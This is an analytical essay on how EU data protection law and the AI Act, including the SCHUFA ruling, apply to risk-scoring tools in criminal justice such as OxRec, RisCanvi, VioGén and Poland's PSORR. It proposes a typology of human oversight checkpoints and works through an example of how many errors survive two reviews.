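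Under Article 26(4) of the AI Act, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's purpose, but the article does not mention accuracy. Article 10 is stricter for providers, whose training and testing data must be as free of errors as possible. A duplicated conviction is relevant to the risk of reoffending, and "representative" describes a set of people better than one man's record. A probation service could therefore comply with Article 26(4) and still compute Martin's score from a false entry.

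Article 26(4) is better suited to problems that affect everyone, such as the Dutch instruction to count volunteering as employment. The Swedish researchers who developed OxRec did not count it that way. The article applies only to the extent that the agency controls the input data. An agency whose staff fill in the form clearly does, but one whose software draws on another body's database may argue that it does not.

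### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar ban, but only a law can authorise an exception, so a prisoner's consent is not enough. That law must at least guarantee the prisoner the right to human intervention.

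An authority can avoid both articles by having a person decide, so it matters whether the "decision" happens when the computer produces a score or when an official acts on it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's highest court to interpret Article 22.

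In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a third party draws strongly on that score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a computed probability. Nobody disputed that scoring by the credit agency SCHUFA was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

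The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal to lend counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would generally be unable to explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges relied on what usually happened to applicants with poor scores, and did not examine what the bank staff had considered. Chiodo and colleagues, however, read the case as being about staff who considered only the score.

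Producing such a score is now illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. If a country authorises it by law, that law must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. The person scored must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. These safeguards cover the calculation as well as the data and the final decision. Using the prisoners' formula for people who had never been in prison, as OxRec's program did, would be unlikely to count as an appropriate procedure.

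### Scores that are said only to inform

After this judgment, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by calling its score advisory, since the court rejected much the same argument from SCHUFA. According to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the ruling means that a decision counts as automated if its outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final step.

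The judges did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". If a European prison service adopted Louisiana's parole rule, its reliance on the score would clearly count as strong, because a moderate score always leads to refusal under that rule. It would not matter that the board can also refuse low-risk prisoners, since a bank can also refuse a customer with a good score.

In Dane County, at the other extreme, judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail set it in 52 per cent of cases. When the PSA recommended cash bail but judges did not see the recommendation, they still set it in 43 per cent. The recommendation may have influenced some decisions, but far fewer than "almost all" of them followed from it.

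It is harder to tell whether RisCanvi falls under SCHUFA. Catalan staff leave its result unchanged about 95 per cent of the time, which resembles the reliance on the score in SCHUFA but doesn't measure how often a high risk level leads the authorities to refuse a prisoner leave or parole. A court would need to know that, and also how many of those prisoners the authorities would have refused anyway, because a man with a violent record may stay in prison with or without a score. This second question hardly arose in SCHUFA, since the German court had found that the score normally determined the outcome.

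In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Under the SCHUFA approach, that assurance would count for little if sentences across hundreds of cases followed the score.

### From credit scores to criminal justice

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) applied the ruling to public bodies in its 2024 advice on software that selects tax returns for inspection, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It considers an ordinary manual check too minor to count as a significant effect. But a higher chance of serious consequences can be significant in itself, and so can automatically storing or sharing a risk rating for other purposes. A "high" rating for reoffending may well increase someone's chance of going to prison, and OxRec's software copied its results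 into the report for the court.

The authority also considers how a type of decision could affect people, rather than how it affected one person. On this view, a prisoner with a low rating has the same protection as one with a high rating, because the computer has profiled both.

SCHUFA should be applied to police and prisons with caution, however, because the judges interpreted the GDPR, and police and prisons mostly come under the directive. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the directive's ban comparable, and an authority could evade it in the same way, by treating the score as preparation for a decision. But part of the judges' reasoning does not apply to the directive, because the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and the directive's right of access does not. A prisoner whose score counted as a decision would still not get the explanation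 that OQ wanted.

Officials also fill in many of the forms used in criminal justice, so a Catalan prison could argue that RisCanvi's result is not "solely" automated because a psychologist's opinions are among the answers. The Dutch authority places human intervention between the automated decision and its consequences, so merely entering data before the decision would not count. But it also accepts that a decision is not fully automated if meaningful human intervention came before it. An officer who interviews Martin and rates his attitude has a much better claim to have intervened than one who copies out his convictions. SCHUFA did not settle this point, because no official had interviewed OQ to produce her score.

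If the court reads the directive the way it reads the GDPR, the ruling therefore probably extends to a rule that attaches a fixed outcome to a score. It is unlikely to cover a judge who hears the defendant and weighs a score among many other facts.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is real. European guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants the official to know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision, and be able to judge whether the result is right in the case at hand. The organisation must also be able to account for this, so that the person affected can contest the decision in court.

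The Dutch probation service claimed that its use of OxRec met that standard, but it would have struggled to prove this because its staff could not see the tool's weights. Staff did meet their clients and write their own assessments, which is far more than a token gesture.

Even where staff do check, an organisation may struggle to prove it. In a policy response, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, lists three concerns the authority had raised about its selection software. One was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the service had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

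Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives more practical advice on people, technology, process and governance. Assessors should consider all relevant factors, including some that the algorithm leaves out. For example, an assessor may notice that a suspiciously large sum flagged by software is due to a misplaced comma, or that a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late had been to the dentist. If she has no room for such judgements, the decision may be "solely automated" even if she signs it.

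One of the draft's questions for organisations is whether assessors can disregard, add to or correct the data in the algorithm. This question connects the downstream checkpoint with the upstream one. A colleague who reviews Martin's form can do this with the data, but the judge usually cannot. The draft does not strictly require the power to correct data, and it states that some of its questions will not fit every process.

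The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also does not assume that more human judgement is always better. People have biases too, and a request for more information can burden the person who receives it. Assessors may also lose confidence in their own view when they have to defend it against a number. The draft gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership, then sees that the software has given the applicant a 9. A Dutch probation worker whose impression conflicts with a percentage is in a similar position.

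The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). In April 2026 it consulted on further guidelines about explaining automated decisions, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. These guidelines concern fully automated decisions, so they would help someone with a risk score only if the score counted as a fully automated decision.

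### The power to override a score

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

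These provisions let overseers reject the output but do not require them to determine in each case whether it is correct. A judge who understands what "high risk" means and is free to disregard the score provides the oversight that Article 14 describes, even if she never opens the file behind it. For reoffending scores, the Act therefore permits informing oversight without requiring validation.

VioGén's override might be more of a problem, since police officers could apparently use it to raise a risk level but not to lower it. The interior ministry could reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". That defence is stronger when a score is used to assign police patrols than when it is used to decide on pretrial detention.

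Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Johann Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), know of no earlier EU rule that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the duty falls on the provider. Design can cause automation bias, but so can an official's motivation and the organisation she works for. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not control these other causes, such as what an agency's own trainers tell staff about the tool.

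This division matters less where one body has both roles. The Dutch probation service ran its own version of OxRec, so if the Act applies, it would probably be both provider and deployer. The roles would be much more separate with a commercial product such as COMPAS.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty, because proving automation bias usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This is a serious obstacle for predictions about one person, but less so when a score is wrong because of false data or faulty software, since researchers can recalculate it, as they did in Allegheny County. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself and not just awareness of it. Regulating the bias itself would be better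 for risk scores, because an official can know about automation bias and still have no time to read the file.

### Two people to confirm a face

The AI Act does require validation in one case, remote biometric identification, such as when software compares a face on a security camera with a database of photographs. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If this rule had applied in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition error, two people would have had to confirm the match before police acted on it.

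But if EU or national lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, they can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities. A police force could therefore be exempt from the check in the very situation where a false match leads to an arrest.

Two people can verify a face match because the man on the camera either is or is not the man in the photograph. Both may get it wrong, but they can often check other evidence, such as an alibi. They cannot verify in the same way that Martin will reoffend, but a legislature could require two people to confirm the number of his convictions before the software uses it. A rule like Article 14(5) would therefore work for a reoffending score at the upstream checkpoint.

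### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of someone committing an offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Systems may still support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a criminal activity if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. For example, a detective with fingerprints and a witness could use software to help assess a suspect's role in a burglary, but police could not use software to predict who will commit a burglary from age, address and character alone.

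Reoffending scores do not fit this exception well. Martin's theft is an objective fact, but the probation officer wants to know whether he will reoffend, not whether he was involved in the theft. Whether her score is legal therefore depends largely on the word "solely". Bijlsma and colleagues read the ban as applying if no human makes the final assessment, so OxRec would be legal as long as probation workers form their own judgement.

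Bijlsma and colleagues' reading, which makes a genuine human assessment a condition for using the score, is more plausible than a stricter one. On the stricter reading, OxRec's risk assessment itself rests "solely" on profiling, because the tool calculates its percentage entirely from a profile, whatever the worker does afterwards. But the Act lists tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, not as prohibited, and that entry would cover little if most such tools were illegal. Under Bijlsma and colleagues' reading, a parole rule like Louisiana's would be very hard to defend, at least if the score came from an AI system.

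### Whether OxRec is an AI system

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The Dutch inspectorate and the probation service agree that OxRec does not learn from new cases but disagree about whether it "infers".

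The inspectorate thinks it does, because OxRec's developers derived its weights from the records of prisoners whose later offences they knew. The inspectorate calls this supervised machine learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument persuasive at first sight but test two objections. The first is that the European Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many risk factors, so a simple rule of thumb could not replace it. The second, stronger objection is that in a classical regression, people choose the variables and how they combine, and the computer only finds the weights. A neural network can discover by itself that, say, young men with many convictions form a separate risk group. Yet the naive Bayes method, common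 in spam filters, also finds only the weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call it machine learning.

The technique alone therefore doesn't settle the question. Methodologists tend to distinguish classical statistics, which aims to explain relationships, from machine learning, which aims to predict new cases. OxRec's purpose is prediction, which supports the inspectorate's conclusion. But that conclusion relies heavily on the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues consider a narrower definition defensible too, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

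They are less convinced by the inspectorate's view that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. The Act excludes systems based only on rules that humans have written, but this exclusion seems meant for tasks like sorting a database, and these tools also rest on statistical research. A tool that staff can complete on paper might fall outside the Act simply because it needs no machine.

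The inspectorate's distinction can be awkward to apply. In RisCanvi, experts chose the weights for some risks and a regression produced the weights for the others. By the inspectorate's reasoning, some of a prisoner's risk levels would come from AI and others would not, even though the same psychologist entered the answers for all of them.

A broad definition of AI could extend the AI Act to everyday statistical methods in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's liberty, although the Act lists this use as high-risk. Excluding these scores seems worse for prisoners and defendants, because a wrong score harms them just as much when it comes from an old statistical method. The duty of accuracy and the limits on automated decisions would still give them some protection, since neither depends on the definition of AI.

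### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Step | Duty | Applies from |
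|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Keep personal data accurate and correct false entries (GDPR, directive) | 2018 |
| Data entry | Use relevant and sufficiently representative input (AI Act, Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Use of the score | Do not decide solely by automated means without a legal exception (GDPR, directive) | 2018 |
| Use of the score | Do not predict offences solely from a profile (AI Act, Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
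| Use of the score | Enable people to understand and override the output (AI Act, Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |

The dates for Articles 14 and 26 apply to new systems. Older systems generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. But providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The inspectorate was therefore right to give August 2030 as the date for OxRec, assuming OxRec is an AI system. The Omnibus did not change that date. The ban in Article 5 has no grace period for older systems.

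The Omnibus also changed two rules that matter for probation services. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help the Dutch probation service find out whether OxRec's neighbourhood item discriminates.

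The 2030 deadline may not apply to OxRec, because the service intends to improve the tool before using it again. If the service relaunches OxRec with recalculated weights before 2 December 2027, it should have until August 2030 to comply. If it makes the same change after that date, a regulator might consider the design significantly different, and the high-risk duties would then apply immediately.

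## Building a typology of checkpoints from the cases

The AI Act requires human oversight of a system as a whole. But in RisCanvi, for instance, a psychologist interviews a prisoner, a colleague confirms his risk level, and a judge may read it months later, and each can catch different errors. A typology is a set of categories with rules for sorting cases into them, and a typology of oversight is more useful if it sorts these people's tasks rather than systems. Building one means choosing a unit and the dimensions that describe it, writing a coding rule for each dimension, classifying the cases, and revising whatever doesn't work.

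### Choosing the unit

The typology's unit is one person's task at one step, with respect to one output. Using the person as the unit would be too broad, because a VioGén officer first enters answers and later reviews the risk level, with different powers each time. Naming the output avoids the ambiguity in Laux's two degrees of oversight.

The date of the rules matters too. Louisiana's parole board could release a man with a moderate TIGER rating in 2021 but not in 2025. A coder should therefore start a new row whenever the person, the step, the output or the powers change.

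Some steps involve no person. In Allegheny County, software fetched each family's records, and no one had the task of checking what it fetched. Such a step should still have a row in the typology, marked "nobody", because errors can pass through it unnoticed.

### Dimensions and coding rules

Each of these six dimensions made a difference in at least one of the cases.

| Dimension | Codes | Coding rule |
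|---|---|---|
| Step | Upstream, downstream | Upstream if the task comes before the software computes the score, downstream if it comes after |
| Role | Validating, informing | Validating if the person must confirm, correct or reject the output before it takes effect; informing if she may use it without establishing whether it is correct |
| Sees | Source, answers, result | Count what she has in front of her for the task, not what she could ask for |
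| May change | Answers, level, decision | Count what the rules let her change herself, and note any limit on direction |
| Independence | Independent, partial, none | Independent if she forms a view from the source before seeing earlier answers or results; partial if she sees them first but has evidence of her own; none if she has only the earlier work or did it herself |
| Reasons | Always, on departure, optional, none | Count what she must write down |

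American prison policies show how the rule on reasons works. The Utah Department of Corrections requires written justification whenever staff place a prisoner at a custody level other than the one his score indicates, so Utah falls under "on departure". In Georgia, an algorithm generates each prisoner's security level, and the state's Department of Corrections has the warden or a designee review it "for final approval and comment if necessary", which is closer to "optional".

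The "may change" dimension should distinguish overrides that an official chooses from those that a policy requires. New Mexico's prisons have mandatory overrides, which move a prisoner to another level under such a policy. *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* found that the prisons overused these overrides and so supervised some prisoners too closely, placing them in Level III facilities when their scores would have placed them in Level II. An official who applies a mandatory override isn't exercising judgement, so if an agency counts these cases together with discretionary overrides, its override rate will make its staff look more sceptical of the score than they are.

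Two people should code every row separately and then compare their codes. If they agree on the facts but choose different codes, the coding rule is too vague.

### Revising the categories

These rules fail in four places when applied to the cases.

The role codes do not fit data entry. An officer answers VioGén's questions before the system produces an output, so she can neither confirm the output nor be informed by it. Her role needs a separate code, "supplies data".

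The rule should add that a role is validating only if the person's disagreement changes or stops the output. Without this addition, the Dutch probation worker seems to fit both the validating and informing codes, because recording a final judgement resembles validation. Disagreement changes the risk level in RisCanvi, but OxRec's figure stays the same when the probation worker disagrees, so her role is coded as informing.

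Louisiana's board cannot hear the case of a prisoner whose rating is above "low", so it has no role there. The entry in that row is therefore "nobody", as it is for the record search in Allegheny.

The typology also cannot classify a tester who recalculates OxRec's results, because her work concerns every client's score at once. The step therefore needs a third value, "system", which also covers the inspectors who read OxRec's code and the auditors who rebuilt RisCanvi's formulas.

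### The six systems

The table covers tasks that concern one person's score. A question mark means a point is not established. The VioGén rows describe the system before its 2025 overhaul, and the OxRec rows describe practice before the February 2026 pause. Kentucky has only one row because Stevenson and Albright studied what judges there did with the score, not how staff produced it.

| Person and task | Step and role | Sees | May change | Independence | Reasons |
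|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS:** official fills in the form | Upstream, supplies data | Source | Answers | First step | ? |
| Wisconsin corrections staff review the risk | Downstream, ? | ? | Level | ? | ? |
| Wisconsin judge passes sentence | Downstream, informing | Case file, some answers, result | Sentence | Partial | Always |
| **TIGER:** official enters the record | Upstream, supplies data | Source | Answers | First step | ? |
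| Board hears a prisoner rated low | Downstream, informing | Prisoner, result | Parole decision | Partial | ? |
| Prisoner rated above low | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| **Kentucky:** judge sets bail terms | Downstream, informing | Case, result | Bail terms | Partial | ? |
| **RisCanvi:** staff answer the items | Upstream, supplies data | Source | Answers | First step | ? |
| Validator reviews the level | Downstream, validating | Answers, result | Level | None or partial | ? |
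| Court reviews a prisoner's classification | Downstream, informing | Case, result | Classification | Partial | ? |
| **VioGén:** officer answers the items | Upstream, supplies data | Source | Answers | First step | Lists her sources |
| Same officer reviews the level | Downstream, validating | Source, answers, result | Level, upwards only | None | ? |
| **OxRec:** worker answers the items | Upstream, supplies data | Source | Answers | First step | ? |
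| Same worker gives her final judgement | Downstream, informing | Source, answers, result | Her judgement, not the figure | None | On departure |
| Judge decides on custody or sentence | Downstream, informing | Advice, result | Decision | Partial | ? |

No downstream task in the table is coded "independent". Judges and board members have their own evidence, but they see the score before they decide. No published rule for any of the six systems requires officials to record their own estimate before seeing the score. None of these tasks includes checking the calculation either, so a fault like OxRec's could go undetected in all of them.

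People who supply data work from the source, and everyone later in the process relies on what they supply. The Wisconsin judge sees some of the answers but has no power to correct the form.

The systems differ most in what an official who doubts the score can do. Suppose a wrongly recorded conviction puts a person one category too high. A RisCanvi validator who notices can lower the level. A VioGén officer who notices only when reviewing the level cannot lower it there and would have to go back to the form. The Dutch worker can write that she disagrees, but the wrong figure still goes to court. A judge in Kentucky or Wisconsin can give the score little weight, but in Louisiana the parole board never meets the prisoner.

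Prison and police staff have the clearest validating roles, while judges and parole boards have informing ones. This makes sense because prison staff have to assign every prisoner a level and can ask a colleague to confirm it.

### Formal and observed roles

The table codes the formal roles that laws, manuals and official descriptions give people. People can act quite differently in practice, so each row needs a second code based on evidence from many cases. The table should keep both codes, because the difference between them is often what an auditor most needs to know.

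A judge may formally weigh a score but nearly always follow it. Her formal role is informing. Coding her observed role from the share of cases in which she follows the score can mislead. Suppose two judges each imprison 95 of every 100 people rated high-risk.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisons after seeing "high" | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Would imprison the same people without the score | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
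| **Difference the score makes** | **5** | **55** |

Judge A mostly agrees with the score, while Judge B mostly defers to it. The bottom row is the better basis for the observed code, and researchers can estimate it by randomly withholding the score, as in Dane County, or by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. They cannot estimate it from a single case, so the judge's assurance in Loomis does not establish his observed role.

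No natural threshold separates a judge who weighs a score from one who simply follows it. A coder should report the difference, 5 or 55, and leave the label to those who need one, such as a court applying the SCHUFA ruling. The difference also does not measure whether the score improved the decisions. Judge B's decisions may be better than Judge A's if the score predicts well.

An official who validates a level without seeing the answers behind it raises a different problem. Georgia's rules describe a validating role. According to the Georgia Department of Corrections, its algorithm weights each factor and produces a level, which the warden or a designee then reviews. If a warden saw only the word "medium" for a man who arrived yesterday, she could approve the level but would have nothing to check it against.

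It is better to leave her role as "validating" and code the information she sees as "result". Together, the two codes identify a checkpoint where the reviewer is supposed to validate the level but cannot establish whether it is correct. Recoding her role as "informing" would hide the fact that nobody had the means to check the level, which everyone later in the process will treat as approved. The English and Welsh prison staff who review suggested security categories are in a similar position.

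The approving official's observed role depends on how many errors she catches. Practice cases containing answers known to be false would measure this. If she approves them all, her signature adds no protection against this kind of error. Georgia also reviews overridden levels every twelve months, and it reviews levels when the computed level has crossed a threshold. An error that nobody questioned and that didn't change the level would not trigger such a review, though the prisoner has a right to request a review and to appeal.

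### How many errors survive two checks

Practice cases also make it possible to estimate how well two checkpoints work together. Let e be the share of forms that contain a wrong answer, u the share of those errors that an upstream check finds and corrects, and d the share that a downstream check would find and correct. If the two checks are independent, the share of forms that keep an error is

e × (1 − u) × (1 − d).

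In an example with invented rates, 100 of 1,000 forms start out wrong (e = 0.10). The upstream check corrects 60 of them (u = 0.60), and the downstream check corrects half of the remaining 40 (d = 0.50), which leaves 20 wrong.

Two reviews are "independent" here if the second reviewer is as likely to find an error that the first one missed as an error that the first one caught. This is often untrue, because an error that a careful officer misses is probably harder to find than the average one.

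Suppose the second reviewer sees only the risk category. She cannot notice an error that leaves the category unchanged. If 30 of the 40 remaining errors are of this kind, she can find only some of the other ten, when the category looks odd to her for that person. If she finds four, 36 wrong forms remain. The 30 errors that do not affect the category may do no harm today, but they stay on the forms and could move people into another category at the next assessment.

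Now suppose she sees every answer but misses every error the first reviewer missed, because both compare the form with the police record and neither can tell when the record itself is wrong. On her own she would still find 50 of the original 100 errors, but all 50 are among the 60 that the first reviewer has already corrected, so she finds none of the other 40. Testing each reviewer separately would still give detection rates of 60 and 50 per cent, and a manager who multiplied the miss rates of 40 and 50 per cent would expect 20 errors to remain instead of 40.

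If the second reviewer's 50 instead included all 40 that the first had missed, no errors would survive. The same two detection rates can therefore leave anywhere from 0 to 40 errors, depending on how many both reviewers miss. To find d for the errors that remain after the first review, a prison has to test the second reviewer on cases that the first one got wrong.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct forms. After the upstream check, 960 of the 1,000 forms are right. If the second reviewer works independently but wrongly changes 2 per cent of these, she creates about 19 new errors while correcting 20 old ones.

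| Second check | Wrong forms left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Independent, finds half of the errors | 20 |
| Sees only the risk category | 36 |
| Misses everything the first reviewer missed | 40 |
| Independent, but spoils 2 per cent of correct forms | about 39 |

When a VioGén officer reviews a risk level based on answers she entered herself, her review probably belongs near the fourth line of the table for anything she misunderstood in the interview. A second reviewer adds the most when she has a different source of information. For Martin's duplicated conviction, that source could be the court file or Martin himself.

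The formula counts only wrong answers on forms. If the software is also faulty, as OxRec's was, every affected score would stay wrong even if reviewers caught every wrong answer.

### Michigan's prison pilot

The Michigan Department of Corrections plans to begin testing a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026, in selected men's prisons (Mathews, 2026, *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*). It developed the system with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation. The department holds about 32,000 people at four levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. A prisoner's level affects how freely they can move, how closely staff supervise them and whether they can take some vocational training or higher education.

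The announcement contains little that a coder can use. Reviews will draw on "real-time data" instead of information that staff collect on a schedule, and the department expects to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement does not explain what information goes into the assessment, whether staff can override the result, how the department arrived at the 30 per cent figure or how it will detect bias.

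The 30 per cent figure could mean several things. Suppose the present method identifies 40 of every 100 prisoners who later become violent. A 30 per cent increase would bring that to 52, 30 per cent fewer misses would bring it to 58, and an increase of 30 percentage points would bring it to 70. None of these measures how many peaceful prisoners the tool would wrongly rate as dangerous.

Older Michigan documents describe a formal role for staff. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Michigan Administrative Code* defines security classification as a determination "based on the experience of correctional administrators", and a committee appointed by the warden takes part in it. The process also already involved statistics. "Statistical Risk Screening", a policy directive (Michigan Department of Corrections, 2019), required a separate review of some prisoners' risk of assault and property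 offences. These documents predate the pilot, so they don't show whether the committee has to approve the new tool's level, weigh it or simply receive it.

The supplier's product page, Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, describes software that tracks every override, lets staff record aggravating or mitigating factors and shows managers where overrides cluster. The software also automates the paperwork "once a staff member determines a status change is appropriate". If Michigan used all of these features, a coder could fill several of the empty cells. But the page describes a product for prison systems in general, and the department has not said that its pilot will work this way.

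Real-time data could also move the upstream checkpoint. If disciplinary reports feed directly into the score, a guard who writes one is supplying data for a risk assessment, perhaps without realizing it. A report naming the wrong prisoner would then affect that prisoner's level before anyone fills in a form. The department has not published enough to show whether the pilot works this way, so a coder should ask which records enter the score and who can correct them.

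The label "AI" does not affect any of these codes, because a warden who approves a level needs to see the answers whether or not the tool is called AI. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* uses the label, while the department's announcement does not.

### Poland's PSORR

Poland's prison service, Służba Więzienna, uses a tool called PSORR (Pogłębiony System Oceny Ryzyka Recydywy, or "In-depth System for Assessing the Risk of Reoffending"). It reported on the tool's first year of use at a conference in February 2025 (*REWOLUCYJNY SYSTEM PSORR-PL*). According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, staff assess everyone sentenced to at least three months in prison and repeat the assessment before decisions such as a first leave or parole.

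The educator (*wychowawca*), who is responsible for the prisoner's rehabilitation, opens and closes the assessment. The educator, a psychologist and a security officer answer its questions independently. The software combines fixed facts, such as earlier convictions and age at the first conflict with the law, with changeable ones, such as finances and addiction, and produces a figure from 20 to 100 per cent.

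None of the six earlier systems has an upstream step like this. When three people answer separately, their answers can reveal disagreement about a judgement such as a prisoner's response to treatment. They protect much less against a false record, because all three people may read the same file and enter the same wrong number of convictions. Published accounts do not explain how the software combines their answers when they differ.

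PSORR's result informs the court's decision. It does not bind the court, according to Tomasz Huminiak, a judge in Opole who heads a division handling prisoners' cases and spoke to Rzeczpospolita. He often finds the written part of the report more valuable than the percentages, because it shows what data staff entered. He also weighs factors differently depending on the crime. He considers job prospects crucial for a man who has failed to pay child maintenance, but gives more weight to apologising and learning to control his temper for someone who insulted an officer.

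Huminiak has seen PSORR produce a negative forecast for a prisoner whom the prison director had recommended. In such a case, he says, the judge has to check what data went into the algorithm. In this one judge's account, an informing role becomes a check on the answers when two sources conflict. If the director had adopted the forecast, there would have been no conflict to prompt the judge to check the data.

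The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister in December 2025 for the source code, the full list of factors, their weights and the false-positive and false-negative rates. It received no answer and in late July 2026 filed a complaint with an administrative court, which had not set a hearing date when *Rzeczpospolita* reported on the case. The foundation also says, in Spider's Web's *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie* (2026), that the public does not know who developed the tool or whether anyone has tested it. The prison service (Służba Więzienna) does name Sebastian Lizińczyk and Grzegorz Bojda as co-creators of the tool, but whether it has been tested remains unknown.

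The missing figures also matter for interpreting the scale. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that no prisoner can score below 20 per cent, although she is certain that some of her clients will not reoffend. Paweł Kobes, of the University of Warsaw, replies that the risk is never zero. He is probably right, but a risk above zero need not be as high as 20 per cent. If the figure is a probability, about one in five people with the lowest score should reoffend, and the prison service could check this against its records. If 20 is just the bottom of the scale, a judge who takes it to mean a one-in-five chance misreads the report.

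| Cell | Michigan's pilot | Poland's PSORR |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Blank | Educator, psychologist, security officer |
| What they see | Blank | Blank |
| Independence upstream | Blank | They answer separately; how the software combines the answers is blank |
| Role downstream | Blank; older rules give prison administrators the decision | Informing, for the court |
| What the person downstream sees | Blank | The court sees the data entered and the result |
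| What she may change | Blank | The court may depart from the result; who can correct an answer afterwards is blank |
| Reasons for departing | Blank | Blank |
| Observed role | No cases yet | Blank, apart from one judge's account |
| System checks | A pilot, but no published method | Blank |

Michigan could fill most of its column by publishing the pilot's instructions to staff. Describing the observed role will require data, which are easiest to collect from the first day. For instance, staff could record their own level before they see the tool's.

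In Poland, the foundation could win everything it has asked for in its case and still not learn how often courts depart from a PSORR forecast. The ministry would have to count those departures from the courts' decisions, preferably separating the cases in which the prison director disagreed with the score from the others.
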